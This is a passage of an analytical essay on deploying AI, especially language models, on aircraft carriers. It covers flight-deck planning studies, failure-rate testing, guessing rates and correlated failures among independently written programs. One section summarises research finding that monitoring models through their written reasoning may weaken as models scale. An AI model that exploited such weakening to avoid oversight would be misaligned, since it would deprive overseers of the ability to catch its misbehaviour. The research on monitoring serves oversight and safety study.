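A language model can be used without anyone first typing in the ship's knowledge, but it learns from text, and the crew had never written down most of what ZOG lacked. Where nobody had entered anything, ZOG had no screen to show, whereas a language model will usually produce an answer even without the relevant knowledge.

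### Nine rules of thumb against an optimizing planner

Thirty years after AIRPLAN, deck supervisors were still replanning launches and landings without help from a computer. In 2013 Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues, in *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*, tested whether an optimizing program could do better. The group, based at MIT, first consulted more than two dozen experienced naval personnel, including former aviators and instructors of deck crews. They described breakdowns and asked what the experts would do. The Navy has no formal training for this, but the answers agreed well enough for the researchers to extract nine rules:

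- In every situation, change the schedule as little as possible, save time without endangering safety, and stop work if anyone is in immediate danger.
- On the deck, spread the work evenly, keep as many catapults and other resources available as possible, and steer traffic towards the middle of the deck.
- For aircraft in the air, keep to the usual landing order, follow the usual parking pattern after landing, and deal with true emergencies at once while less critical faults wait if necessary.

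To check the rules, the researchers applied them to sample problems and asked the experts whether the resulting plans were right.

The competing planner used integer linear programming, a method for finding the best combination of many yes-or-no choices. Each choice *y*ᵢⱼₖ equals 1 if aircraft *i* starts task *j* at time step *k*, and 0 otherwise. The planner looks for the choices that minimize

Σ *p*ᵢ (*t*ᵢⱼ + *k*Δ*t*) *y*ᵢⱼₖ

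Here *t*ᵢⱼ is the expected duration of the task and *k*Δ*t* is its start time, so the bracket is the task's end time. The weight *p*ᵢ is the aircraft's priority, which starts at 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 and rises to 5 in an emergency. The schedule must also meet fixed constraints. For example, two neighbouring catapults may not launch at once, and a leaking aircraft must start landing before a set time limit. An exact solution took more than three seconds in the hardest case, so the researchers used a faster search that stopped after half a second and came within about 2 percent of the best possible score.

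They compared the two methods in a simulated flight deck with random variation in task times. In each of three scenarios something went wrong, and an operator replanned, either by applying the rules by hand or by using the planner. They also ran each scenario without replanning as a baseline. They repeated every combination thirty times, for a total of 270 runs.

| Scenario | What went wrong | Average mission time, experts' rules | Average mission time, planner |
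|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: 20 aircraft launching | A catapult failed | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Moderate: 20 aircraft landing | One aircraft had a fuel leak and another a hydraulic failure | 55.5 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Complex: 18 aircraft landing with little fuel | A supervisor ordered two extra launches, then an aircraft developed a fuel leak | 45.9 minutes | 47.2 minutes |

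Ryan and colleagues used nine measures of safety, time and workload, though not all of them applied to every scenario. Of the 17 comparisons they counted, the rules did better in 11, the planner did better in 3, and 3 showed no difference. The planner did better only in the moderate scenario, on measures of overall efficiency. In the complex scenario, the rules did better on all six measures compared.

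This score overstates the difference. Mission times differed by about a minute at most, and several measures overlap, since an aircraft that taxis longer is also active longer. One measure was how soon a leaking aircraft landed, and the rules were designed to land it as early as possible.

The rules often did better partly because they accounted for crew movements. The planner used average times for each task and ignored where the crew were standing, because including more than a hundred moving people would have made the problem too large to solve in time. In the simple scenario, its plans took no longer overall but kept crew and aircraft busy for longer, about one extra minute per crew member. The experts had learned from years on deck how long it takes people to get into place.

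The planner also changed too much. In the complex scenario it altered the landing position of almost every aircraft, yet moved the leaking one forward by only one place. Each change took a little time in the simulation, which the formula did not count, and together these delays cancelled the planner's gains. The rules put the leaking aircraft first and moved each aircraft that had been ahead of it back one place.

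The third reason, the experts' caution, is less clearly an advantage. In the moderate scenario, the rules moved the leaking aircraft forward by eleven places, while the planner moved it forward by one. The planner was only required to land it before its fuel ran too low, and it saved about a minute by cutting the margin. The researchers found no significant loss of safety and suggest that the deck may allow more flexibility than the experts assume. Their test was too small to settle this, because thirty runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to about one in ten. The rules also protect against rare events, such as a bad landing that closes the landing strip for half an hour.

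The researchers found no published timings of deck work, so they estimated the simulation's timings from interviews, videos and observation. Naval staff thought the simulation realistic, but nobody formally validated it. The experiment also tested the experts' rules rather than the experts themselves, who might do better than their rules, or worse when tired.

Unlike a language model, this planner contains only terms and constraints that its designers wrote, so when it performed badly they could find out why and add what was missing. A crew could learn that it tends to reshuffle the landing order, and watch for that. If a language model wrote the plans, the crew could collect examples of bad ones but could not trace them to a missing term.

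A ship could still use a specified program to check a language model's plan, because testing whether a plan breaks a constraint is much easier than finding the best plan. The check would catch neighbouring catapults launching together, but it would miss anything its designers had left out, as these researchers left out the crew's positions.

### Where the organization cannot absorb the errors

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that nobody should deploy AI where the people and procedures around it cannot achieve high reliability. His example is the face recognition software that police in South Wales used at 15 public events. It found 234 people with outstanding warrants and produced 2,451 false alarms, so 91 percent of the alarms were wrong. Dietterich thinks a police force could handle this if staff checked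 each alarm, but an officer with a body camera facing someone who may be armed could not, even with the same software.

On a carrier, the rule applies to each job separately. A maintenance office may have time to check a model's answers against the manual, but the tower does not when an aircraft is seconds from landing. The ship's general reputation for reliability is therefore not enough to decide whether a model is acceptable for a particular job.

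The rule is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can be sure that an organization is highly reliable until it has been tested, and reliability can decline. Meeting the condition is also not enough, because a crew that is very good at catching people's errors may still miss a model's.

Dietterich also proposes that AI systems watch the human team for signs of overconfidence or reduced attention, and have the power to halt operations. This fits awkwardly with his rule, because the software would have to act, and act quickly. On a carrier, a halt caused by a false alarm could keep aircraft with little fuel in the air. The rule would require a crew that could recognize the false alarm and override the halt within minutes.

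Scharre reached a similar position by studying weapons. In the CNAS report, he observes that people make different mistakes, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment, but copies of an autonomous system can. An automated weapon might therefore fail less often than a person and still do more damage. He also accepts most of Perrow's argument about complex, tightly coupled systems.

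According to Dietterich's summary of *Army of None* (2018), Scharre nevertheless suggests that autonomous weapons are safe only in the hands of an HRO. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard, while using Aegis, an automated ship-defence system. The Navy then adopted HRO practices on its Aegis cruisers.

*Gettysburg*, which shot down the Super Hornet in 2024, is also an Aegis cruiser. The investigators blamed poor training and the crew's failure to speak up, which are failures of HRO practice, so the incident does not refute Scharre. But it weakens any assurance that a ship can use automation safely just because its community once adopted the right habits. The crew must still have those habits when it uses the system, and an outsider may not be able to tell that they have lapsed.

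Both arguments focus on the organization that operates the system. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, notes that scholars have proposed the HRO model for autonomous weapons, but points to earlier causes of accidents in how the military buys systems and develops their software. A crew can decline to give a job to an AI model that behaves badly, but it has little influence on how a company built the model.

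### AI on carriers and their escorts in late 2026

The Navy's terms for AI are too broad to identify the software aboard a carrier. In October 2026 the Navy ordered that "super intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence" in its terminology, according to *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026). Like the old term, the new one can cover a language model, a camera system that recognizes ships, and a program for planning flights. These have different faults, so it is more useful to ask what kind of software a system contains and what job it does.

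The most visible change on carriers is the arrival of equipment for controlling drones. USS *Theodore Roosevelt* is the first carrier with a built-in Unmanned Air Warfare Center (Barrett, *USS Theodore Roosevelt becomes first carrier with built-in Unmanned Air Warfare Center*, August 2026). The centre will support the MQ-25A Stingray, an uncrewed tanker that refuels fighters in the air. The Navy has also tried out a centre on USS *Ronald Reagan*. During a sea trial in the Pacific, the crew used satellites to control an MQ-25A test aircraft in Illinois, more than 2,100 miles away. Lockheed Martin supplied the control software (Seapower, *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station*, 2026). The test took place in October, before the drone's first flight from a carrier (Aviation Week, *U.S. Navy Ship Operates Boeing MQ-25 From Afar In New Test*).

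This software has an acting job because its commands move an aircraft, but nothing in the public descriptions suggests that it is a language model. The Navy designed the test as one of a series to check procedures, networks and interfaces. Operating an aircraft on the ground or in the air in Illinois is very different from operating one on a crowded deck.

Other uncrewed vessels now sail with the carriers. A large drone ship joined the *Theodore Roosevelt* strike group on 14 October 2026, according to *US Navy Deploys First Strike Group Equipped With A 'Large-Size' Drone Ship* (Kantor, 2026). *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026) called the deployment a historic first.

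The Navy has also awarded a contract for an advisory AI system on five *Arleigh Burke*-class destroyers, the type that commonly escorts carriers (Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026)). It uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect and classify other vessels, and alerts the sailors on watch when one is on a dangerous course. This is one of the easier jobs to check, because the sailors can compare an alert with the radar and, in daylight, with the view from the bridge.

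The same system will be able to receive software updates at sea, which will let the Navy correct faults quickly. But a crew may spend months learning which vessels the system tends to miss before an update changes that.

In September 2026, the Navy tested a system called Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning with autonomous aircraft. *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026) describes it as a means of sharing information. Like the MIT planner, it would affect aircraft through plans, so its safety depends partly on whether anyone still challenges those plans.

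On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon made ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, available on its GenAI.mil platform for work with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). As far as the public record shows, no US carrier uses a language model to direct aircraft or set flight-deck equipment. But the Navy Department has a strategy to "weaponize" data and AI (Barrett (2026), in *Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI*), so there is pressure to find more uses.

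A general chatbot differs from the other systems because nobody has to install it for a particular job. The vessel-detection software can only report vessels, and AIRPLAN could only handle the flight operations its rules covered. A sailor with access to a chatbot can ask it to summarize a log and later ask it to explain a step in repairing the arresting gear. The second request gives the model a job that affects aircraft, and the captain may never learn about the request.

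## Finding out how a model fails before it goes aboard

A captain who cannot foresee every request sailors will make to a chatbot has to judge it by how it tends to fail. A mechanic can fairly quickly work out how a steel cable tends to fail, but testers can only partly do this for a language model.

### What mechanics know about a cable

An arresting cable breaks for a few known reasons, mainly wear, overload and bad fitting. Wear shows as broken strands, so sailors can look for it between landings, and they replace the cable after a set number of landings. Engineers can also pull a few sample cables apart on a test stand and compare the breaking load with the pull of a landing jet. If the cable can take several times that pull, they can trust it without observing a million landings. Catapults have similar warning signs, such as worn seals and lost steam pressure.

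This kind of knowledge does not prevent accidents by itself, as the missing washer on *Truman* showed. The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986 because a rubber O-ring seal failed in cold weather. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsafe at any AUC* that some people at NASA and its contractors had known of the risk.

Unless someone changes its parameters, a language model is the same after a year aboard as on the first day, so the crew has no wear to look for and no sensible date to replace it. Its errors depend on what someone types in, and often on chance, because developers commonly set models to vary their answers. An inspection between landings cannot find an error that appears only when a sailor asks a particular question in a particular way. A wrong answer may also be as fluent as a right one, so the output gives little warning.

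### Which questions a model gets wrong

A crew could manage without knowing what causes the errors if it could predict where they would occur. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether people can make such predictions. The study covers 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and the open BLOOM project. Current models are far more capable, so its error rates are out of date, but its method is still a good template for testing a model before it goes aboard.

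The researchers gave the models five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling words, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and reorganizing information such as lists and schedules. They put each question in 15 natural wordings, collected about 4.2 million answers, and sorted these into correct, incorrect and avoidant (the model gave no real answer). In a separate survey, people estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely an average person was to fail at each kind of question. Unscrambling "efe" scored about 18 and unscrambling a sixteen-letter word about 97.

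On average, the models did worse on questions that people rated as harder, but they also failed on some of the easiest ones. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent accuracy even at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and it was nearly error-free only on science questions of up to medium difficulty. These results show that it was unsafe to infer from a model's success on a hard problem that it would solve an easy one, as a sailor would naturally do.

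Wording mattered too. The researchers give the example of a model that fails when someone asks it to add 3913 and 92 in words but succeeds when the same sum is typed as an equation. They measured this sensitivity with a stability score,

*s* = ½ [P(right again | right) + P(not right again | not right)]

where "again" means the same question in another wording, picked at random. A score of 1 means that wording makes no difference, and ½ means that the result in one wording gives no information about the result in the next. Models that developers had trained further to follow instructions scored higher than raw ones, but some questions at every level of difficulty remained sensitive to wording.

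In a second survey, people judged whether each of the models' answers was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers as right, even on questions they could see were hard. They did so rarely enough to be safe only on easy additions and on a wider range of word puzzles, whose answers are easy to check. This is a reason to give models jobs in which checking the work takes much less skill than doing it. A sailor can check a model's page reference by turning to the page, but checking its diagnosis of a hydraulic fault takes a hydraulics specialist.

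Most participants were not experts, which the researchers list as a limitation. A chief with twenty years on the arresting gear would probably catch more wrong answers about it than a member of the public, but might also be overconfident, and the study does not help decide between these possibilities. It also did not include models that write out their reasoning or use outside tools, as most leading models now do. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples, which they call anecdotal, of the same problems in models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples can show that the problems still occurred, but not how often.

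Testers still check whether a model is sensitive to wording. The Artificial Analysis Decision Index, from an independent firm that compares AI models, includes a test of whether a model's decision stays the same when someone reorders or rewords the options or negates the question. A ship could run a similar test on its own maintenance questions by having sailors of different ranks and regions ask the same question in their own words and counting how often the answer changes.

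### How often leading models guess

A model does less harm by declining to answer than by answering wrongly. In the *Nature* study, later models declined less and less, and GPT-4 almost never did. Many of the questions that earlier models had avoided now got plausible wrong answers. The study measured this shift as the share of incorrect answers among all incorrect and avoidant answers.

Artificial Analysis publishes essentially the same fraction for current models as a "hallucination rate", based on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on a broad range of topics. The rate is the share of questions that a model guessed at, out of those it did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50 percent does not mean that half of all its answers are wrong.

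The first two rates in the table are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the other three are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The last two columns are calculated by assuming that each model can answer 60 questions in 100. The 60 is only for illustration, and the actual number differs between models.

| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of the answers given that are wrong |
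|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | 24 | 28% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 55% | 22 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 20 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 4 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 2 | 3% |

The differences between models matter more than any single figure. At least two leading models of 2026 decline most of the questions they cannot answer, so the trend of 2020 to 2023, in which better models guessed more, was not inevitable. A buyer can therefore require a model to decline most of the questions it cannot answer.

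A low rate is not enough, though, because a model that declined every question would score zero. A high rate isn't always decisive either, because GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-best factual accuracy of the models tested and so had fewer questions left to guess at. An evaluator needs both the rate and the accuracy. The share of given answers that are wrong is probably the closest measure to what a mechanic experiences.

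The rates do not transfer directly to a ship. Artificial Analysis (2026) chooses questions that are hard for current models, and in October it removed those that had become too easy or were already public. The rates above are therefore not comparable with most earlier ones. A tool that works from approved manuals may guess less than these figures suggest, or more where the manual has no answer. The ship's own trial can test this by including questions that the manuals do not answer, such as the torque for a bolt that does not exist, and counting how often the model supplies an answer.

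### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a model passes every trial. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If a model's failure rate were 3/*n*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure would be about 5 percent, because e⁻³ is about 0.05, and a higher rate would make that chance smaller. After *n* clean trials, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

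The table applies this rule to the number of arresting-gear settings that crews made in the 1980s.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Equivalent in arresting-gear settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Half a day of heavy flying or less |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 to 5 days of heavy flying |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Most of a deployment, or all of it |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7.5 to 10 deployments |
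| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 75 to 100 deployments |

The last row corresponds to the Berkeley group's estimate for serious setting errors. One ship would need about fifty years of continuous deployment to complete the 3 million trials, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million. No carrier crew has proved its record this way. The engineer with the test stand avoids the problem by knowing why cables break and how much margin a new one has, but a tester without that knowledge has to rely on the number of trials and failures.

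Relying on the crew to catch the model's errors shortens the test of the model but adds a test of the crew. If the crew misses only one of the model's errors in 1,000, the model itself needs to err no more than once in 1,000 settings, which 3,000 trials without an error can show. But to show that the crew misses so few, the crew would have to catch 3,000 of the model's errors without missing one. At one error per 1,000 settings, those errors would take three million settings to collect. Testers could plant errors instead and need far fewer settings, but the planted errors would have to resemble the model's own, which nobody can list in advance.

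Testing ashore avoids the wait, since a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $10 per million written. Three million questions of 1,000 tokens each, with 200-token answers, would cost about $12,000. Long written reasoning before each answer could raise the cost more than tenfold, which is still little for a navy. The hard part is finding three million realistic questions with known right answers. A simulator can generate them, but only with the variations its makers thought of.

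Random trials are also a poor way to find rare kinds of failure. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a program while searching for the disturbances that would hurt it most, and found failures that random disturbances would almost never have produced. A trial before a model goes aboard therefore needs both random questions drawn from the ship's real work, to estimate how often the model fails, and people who try to make it fail, to find out in what ways it can. Their results should not be included in the 3/*n* calculation, because their questions are not random.

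Testers can also look for patterns in the failures they collect. Williams and Yampolskiy describe Pandora, a tool that fits a simple decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to the cases in which an image-captioning program fails. The tree predicts which new images will cause failures, although the captioning program remains opaque. A ship's tester could try this with a language model and might learn, for instance, that most errors involve part numbers or tables that run over two pages. Sailors could remember and use such a rule, but it would cover only the kinds of error that had already turned up.

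### When conditions or the model change

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future use will resemble the trials. A model's performance on a calm deployment with familiar aircraft is weak evidence of how it will perform on a night in combat when half the reports are garbled. When a new type of aircraft joins the air wing, the arresting-gear team can work out the required force from the aircraft's weight and speed, because the physics is the same. But a model's earlier trials contain nothing about the new type, so the tester has to run new trials for it.

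Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. The airliner version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. The subsystem was ordinary engineered equipment, so opacity was not the cause. A model's record in an office is even weaker evidence of how it will perform on a flight deck, because nobody can list the differences between the two settings that matter to the model.

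Software can also fail late for reasons that no trial ashore would reveal. Williams and Yampolskiy describe the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted themselves to the machine they were running. During long steady periods, these controllers received too little information to keep their estimates correct, so the estimates slowly drifted until the machine began to oscillate. The oscillation supplied the missing information, the controller corrected itself and operation looked normal again. Designers could not predict this because it happened only with a real machine attached. Encouragingly, engineers did work out the cause, but they had to see the failure first.

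A frozen language model does not drift in this way, since its numbers stay fixed, but developers replace their models often. When OpenAI moved from GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol, the model gained 2 points on Artificial Analysis' overall index but lost 14 on one of the coding tests, because it was more likely to omit key facts. The overall score would make the update look welcome even to a mechanic who then received a repair instruction that omitted a washer, and omissions are especially hard to notice. Strictly speaking, each update sets *n* back to zero, because the clean trials were run on a different model.

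The remedy takes fairly little work. If the ship runs its own copy of the model, the Navy can refuse updates until someone has repeated the trials with the same questions and compared the errors as well as the total score. Until then, the ship keeps the faults the update would correct. A crew that uses a chatbot on a shared platform probably has no say in when the model changes, so it should at least demand notice.

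Kroll and colleagues would not accept even a perfect set of trials as proof that the model is safe to use. They argue that good test results are necessary but cover only one component, while accidents can arise from how working components and people affect one another. This argument is fair, and close to Perrow's. But the crew needs some idea of how the model fails before it can study how the model affects the rest of the ship, so the trials still come first.

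### Explanations and visible reasoning

An operator might need fewer trials if the model's output showed when to distrust it. The simplest approach is to ask the model to explain its answer. Williams and Yampolskiy urge scepticism about such explanations, citing experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. When the right hemisphere caused an action for reasons the left had no access to, the left confidently invented an explanation. A plausible explanation therefore doesn't prove that people or models have insight into their own reasons.

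They also argue that a system which reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to repair than one that gives misleading reasons. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges that disagreed confused the operators further. As evidence that explanations can help, they cite a simulated household robot whose failures a second program explained in plain language, for example that an object was too far away. The explanations were right about 90 percent of the time and helped inexperienced users correct the failures. The robot had a known set of possible failures, so researchers could compare each explanation with the true cause. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model, so a sailor cannot know how often its explanations are right.

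Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If a model recommends the wrong part and its reasoning shows that it read the wrong line of a table, a ship's mechanic can see the mistake at once. The text would also help people investigate errors afterwards. But it takes time to read, so it is of little use to anyone with an aircraft seconds from landing. A model may also reach an answer without writing down the steps that mattered.

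Researchers disagree somewhat about how long people will be able to monitor models by reading their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had trouble shaping their written reasoning on request. The company found this reassuring because a model that cannot control the text can hardly use it to mislead a reader. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how training affects models' ability to control their written reasoning and to reason without writing anything down. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. The two findings are compatible because the first describes the models of the time and the second predicts a trend.

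The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, came to a similar view in December. Its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The paper is mainly about AI agents that misbehave, rather than ordinary mistakes such as a wrong torque value. The finding still matters to a ship, because a crew that learned to rely on reading a model's reasoning could find it less informative after an update. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

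Specialists can use interpretability tools to trace parts of the network's computation without relying on what the model writes. But these tools cannot yet predict errors in general, a sailor cannot use them at a workstation, and a vendor may not give the Navy the access they require. Two Oxford researchers, Osborne and Barez (2026), write in *Expert Comment* that better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI are urgently needed.

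Kroll and colleagues also object that interpretability tools and monitoring after release can shift responsibility for safety onto the people who use a product. On a carrier, a twenty-year-old could be blamed for missing a flaw in a page of a model's reasoning. For now, explanations and visible reasoning can help with investigations and unhurried work, but they cannot replace trials.

### Relying on people and other things nobody fully understands

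Crews already rely on many things they do not understand. Pilots cannot explain the chips in their radar, and no officer can see what a sailor is thinking. Doctors, too, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A defender of the model can argue that if a good record is enough in these cases, it should be enough for the model too.

The radar is the weakest of these examples because its manufacturer understands it, even though the pilot does not, and can list its common faults for the ship's technicians. A language model is opaque even to the people who built it.

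Aspirin is a better example because it shows that trials can justify trust in a drug without any knowledge of how it works. The trial results stay useful because human bodies change little from one decade to the next. Trials could likewise justify trust in a frozen model that always does the same narrow job, but not in a model that changes every few months and that sailors use for any task they think of.

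The hardest objection to answer is the comparison with people, who are also opaque and make many mistakes. A model could well make fewer mistakes than the sailor it replaces. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, cite estimates that human failure causes between 50 and 90 percent of accidents, depending on the industry. They also warn that the label "human error" tends to hide deeper causes.

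But researchers know much about how people fail. They distinguish errors of omission, where someone leaves out a step, from errors of commission, where someone takes a wrong one. They also distinguish slips in carrying out a plan from mistakes in making it. They know that fatigue, stress and overload make errors more likely. Methods such as THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) estimate the chance of an error in a given task. Xiao and colleagues concede that these methods have little data and still depend on expert judgment, so the advantage in predicting human errors over those of language models is one of degree.

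Shipmates also know things that no method provides. They get tired and confused in the same ways as the person they are checking, so they can guess when the tower operator is likely to slip, such as late in a long day when two similar aircraft arrive in a row. They may also hear doubt in a voice on the circuit. A model's typed answer gives no such sign unless its developer trained it to express doubt, and the guessing rates show how unevenly developers have done so.

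As a rough calculation, suppose again that a person errs once in 1,000 settings and the crew misses one in 1,000 of those errors, so one serious error gets through per million settings. If a model errs a tenth as often, but its mistakes are strange enough that the crew misses one in 100, the rate is still one in a million and the ship is no safer. If the crew misses one in ten, ten times as many serious errors get through as with the person.

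The reply therefore refutes the claim that a crew must understand a component before using it, but it does not show that a model deserves the trust a crew gives a colleague. It is most convincing for jobs like finding the right page in a manual, where crews already accept fallible helpers because anyone can check the result by reading the page.

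## Keeping the cross-checks independent

The share of a model's errors that a crew catches depends on the number of people checking, but even more on whether they would all go wrong at the same time. The carrier crews of the 1980s had many ways of backing one another up, most of which worked because the backup differed from what it backed up.

### Backups on a crowded ship

Rochlin and colleagues started from two textbook forms of redundancy. In duplication, two units do the same job, and in overlap, their areas of work partly coincide. The Navy used both to some extent, for instance in checking the weapons loaded for a mission. But a ship has no room for a second copy of every department, so it also needed forms that took up less room. One was the slack in units that normally worked below their limit, which the researchers saw used in a drill when the bridge took simulated casualties. The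 Navy relied even more on people who knew a second job and could form a shadow unit if the primary one failed.

The Combat Direction Center, from which the ship fights, combined several of these. Fairly junior officers made crucial decisions in this one vulnerable place. Senior officers oversaw them even in calm periods, and other people were "just watching" from elsewhere. No other place on the ship could replace the whole centre, but each of its tasks had a backup somewhere in the battle group. For example, a radar plane or another ship could direct the fighters. The researchers remark that such backups differ in pattern and structure from the primary system. This makes it less likely that whatever disabled the centre would also disable its replacement.

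The listeners on the arresting-gear circuit caught calls that differed from what they expected, rather than taking over a task. This works only if their expectations come from a source other than the call, such as a view of the aircraft or their own knowledge of the job.

Separate teams set the four arresting engines, so only an error by the tower could make all four settings wrong together. Suppose a ship gave the tower a model to identify incoming aircraft, and gave copies of it to the engine rooms and the LSO's platform to confirm the setting. An image that misled one copy would probably mislead the others, so the added checks would fail together and all four engines would have the same wrong setting. A model that only planned the landing order could do similar damage. If its schedule wrongly listed a Super Hornet, listeners would expect one and hear nothing odd when the tower called a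 Super Hornet.

In both cases the model would be a second point of collective failure, and it might not appear in any diagram of the arresting gear. If the model stopped working, the primary unit and any shadow unit that needs it would lose it at the same moment.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

If two checks each miss 1 error in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a cause that defeats both. With *q* for the miss rate of one check and *β* for the shared fraction of its misses, the chance that both miss is approximately

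*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

For *q* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925. The second check now reduces the errors that get through by a factor of about nine, not a hundred. The table extends the calculation to more checks, assuming the shared cause defeats all of them.

| Number of checks | No shared cause | 1 miss in 100 has a shared cause | 1 miss in 10 has a shared cause |
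|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 12 | 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last column, the third check adds almost nothing and the next nine add even less, so only removing the shared cause would help. The figure of 1 in 10²⁴ is unrealistic because a dozen real listeners would at least hear the same noise on the circuit and work the same hours.

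Unreliable checks can also work well together if they are independent. Ten listeners who each missed half of all errors would together miss only 1 in 1,024 if their lapses were independent. The crews of the 1980s may therefore have caught nearly everything even if individual listeners were quite unreliable. If so, a model that gave every listener the same wrong expectation would remove most of the protection, even with the same number of listeners.

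### Programs written separately with the same faults

Software engineers once hoped to get independent checks by having several teams write the same program and letting the majority decide. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written this way fail independently. (Nancy Leveson, an engineer, later criticized the HRO researchers.) Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

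In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. The table's expected number for 1986 is calculated from the test statistic in the original paper.

| | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
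|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Cases on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and on two cases eight of them failed at once. For the agents' programs the ratio was only 3.7, but it was 155 among those written in Pascal, the language the students had used, so the lower overall ratio does not show that the agents were more independent.

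Most of the students' programs were very good, and the shared faults were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gave the same result as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a line. The agents also made geometric mistakes, and many of their programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. Separate authors made the same mistakes because the same parts of the problem were hard, which keeping the authors apart could not change.

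Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines, and they did not conclude that voting was useless. The 2026 experiment supports the view that voting can help. Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio from the 48 programs and let the majority decide, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. About 68 percent of the trios never failed, while the remaining 5,452 failed about 416 times each. Voting prevented the failures caused by faults in only one program, but almost none of those caused by shared faults.

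Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar result with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain, so asking one model five times is a weak check. Programs were also more likely to fail together on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values. If the same holds for the questions a ship's crew asks, the checks would be weakest in unusual situations.

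### How often different models give the same wrong answer

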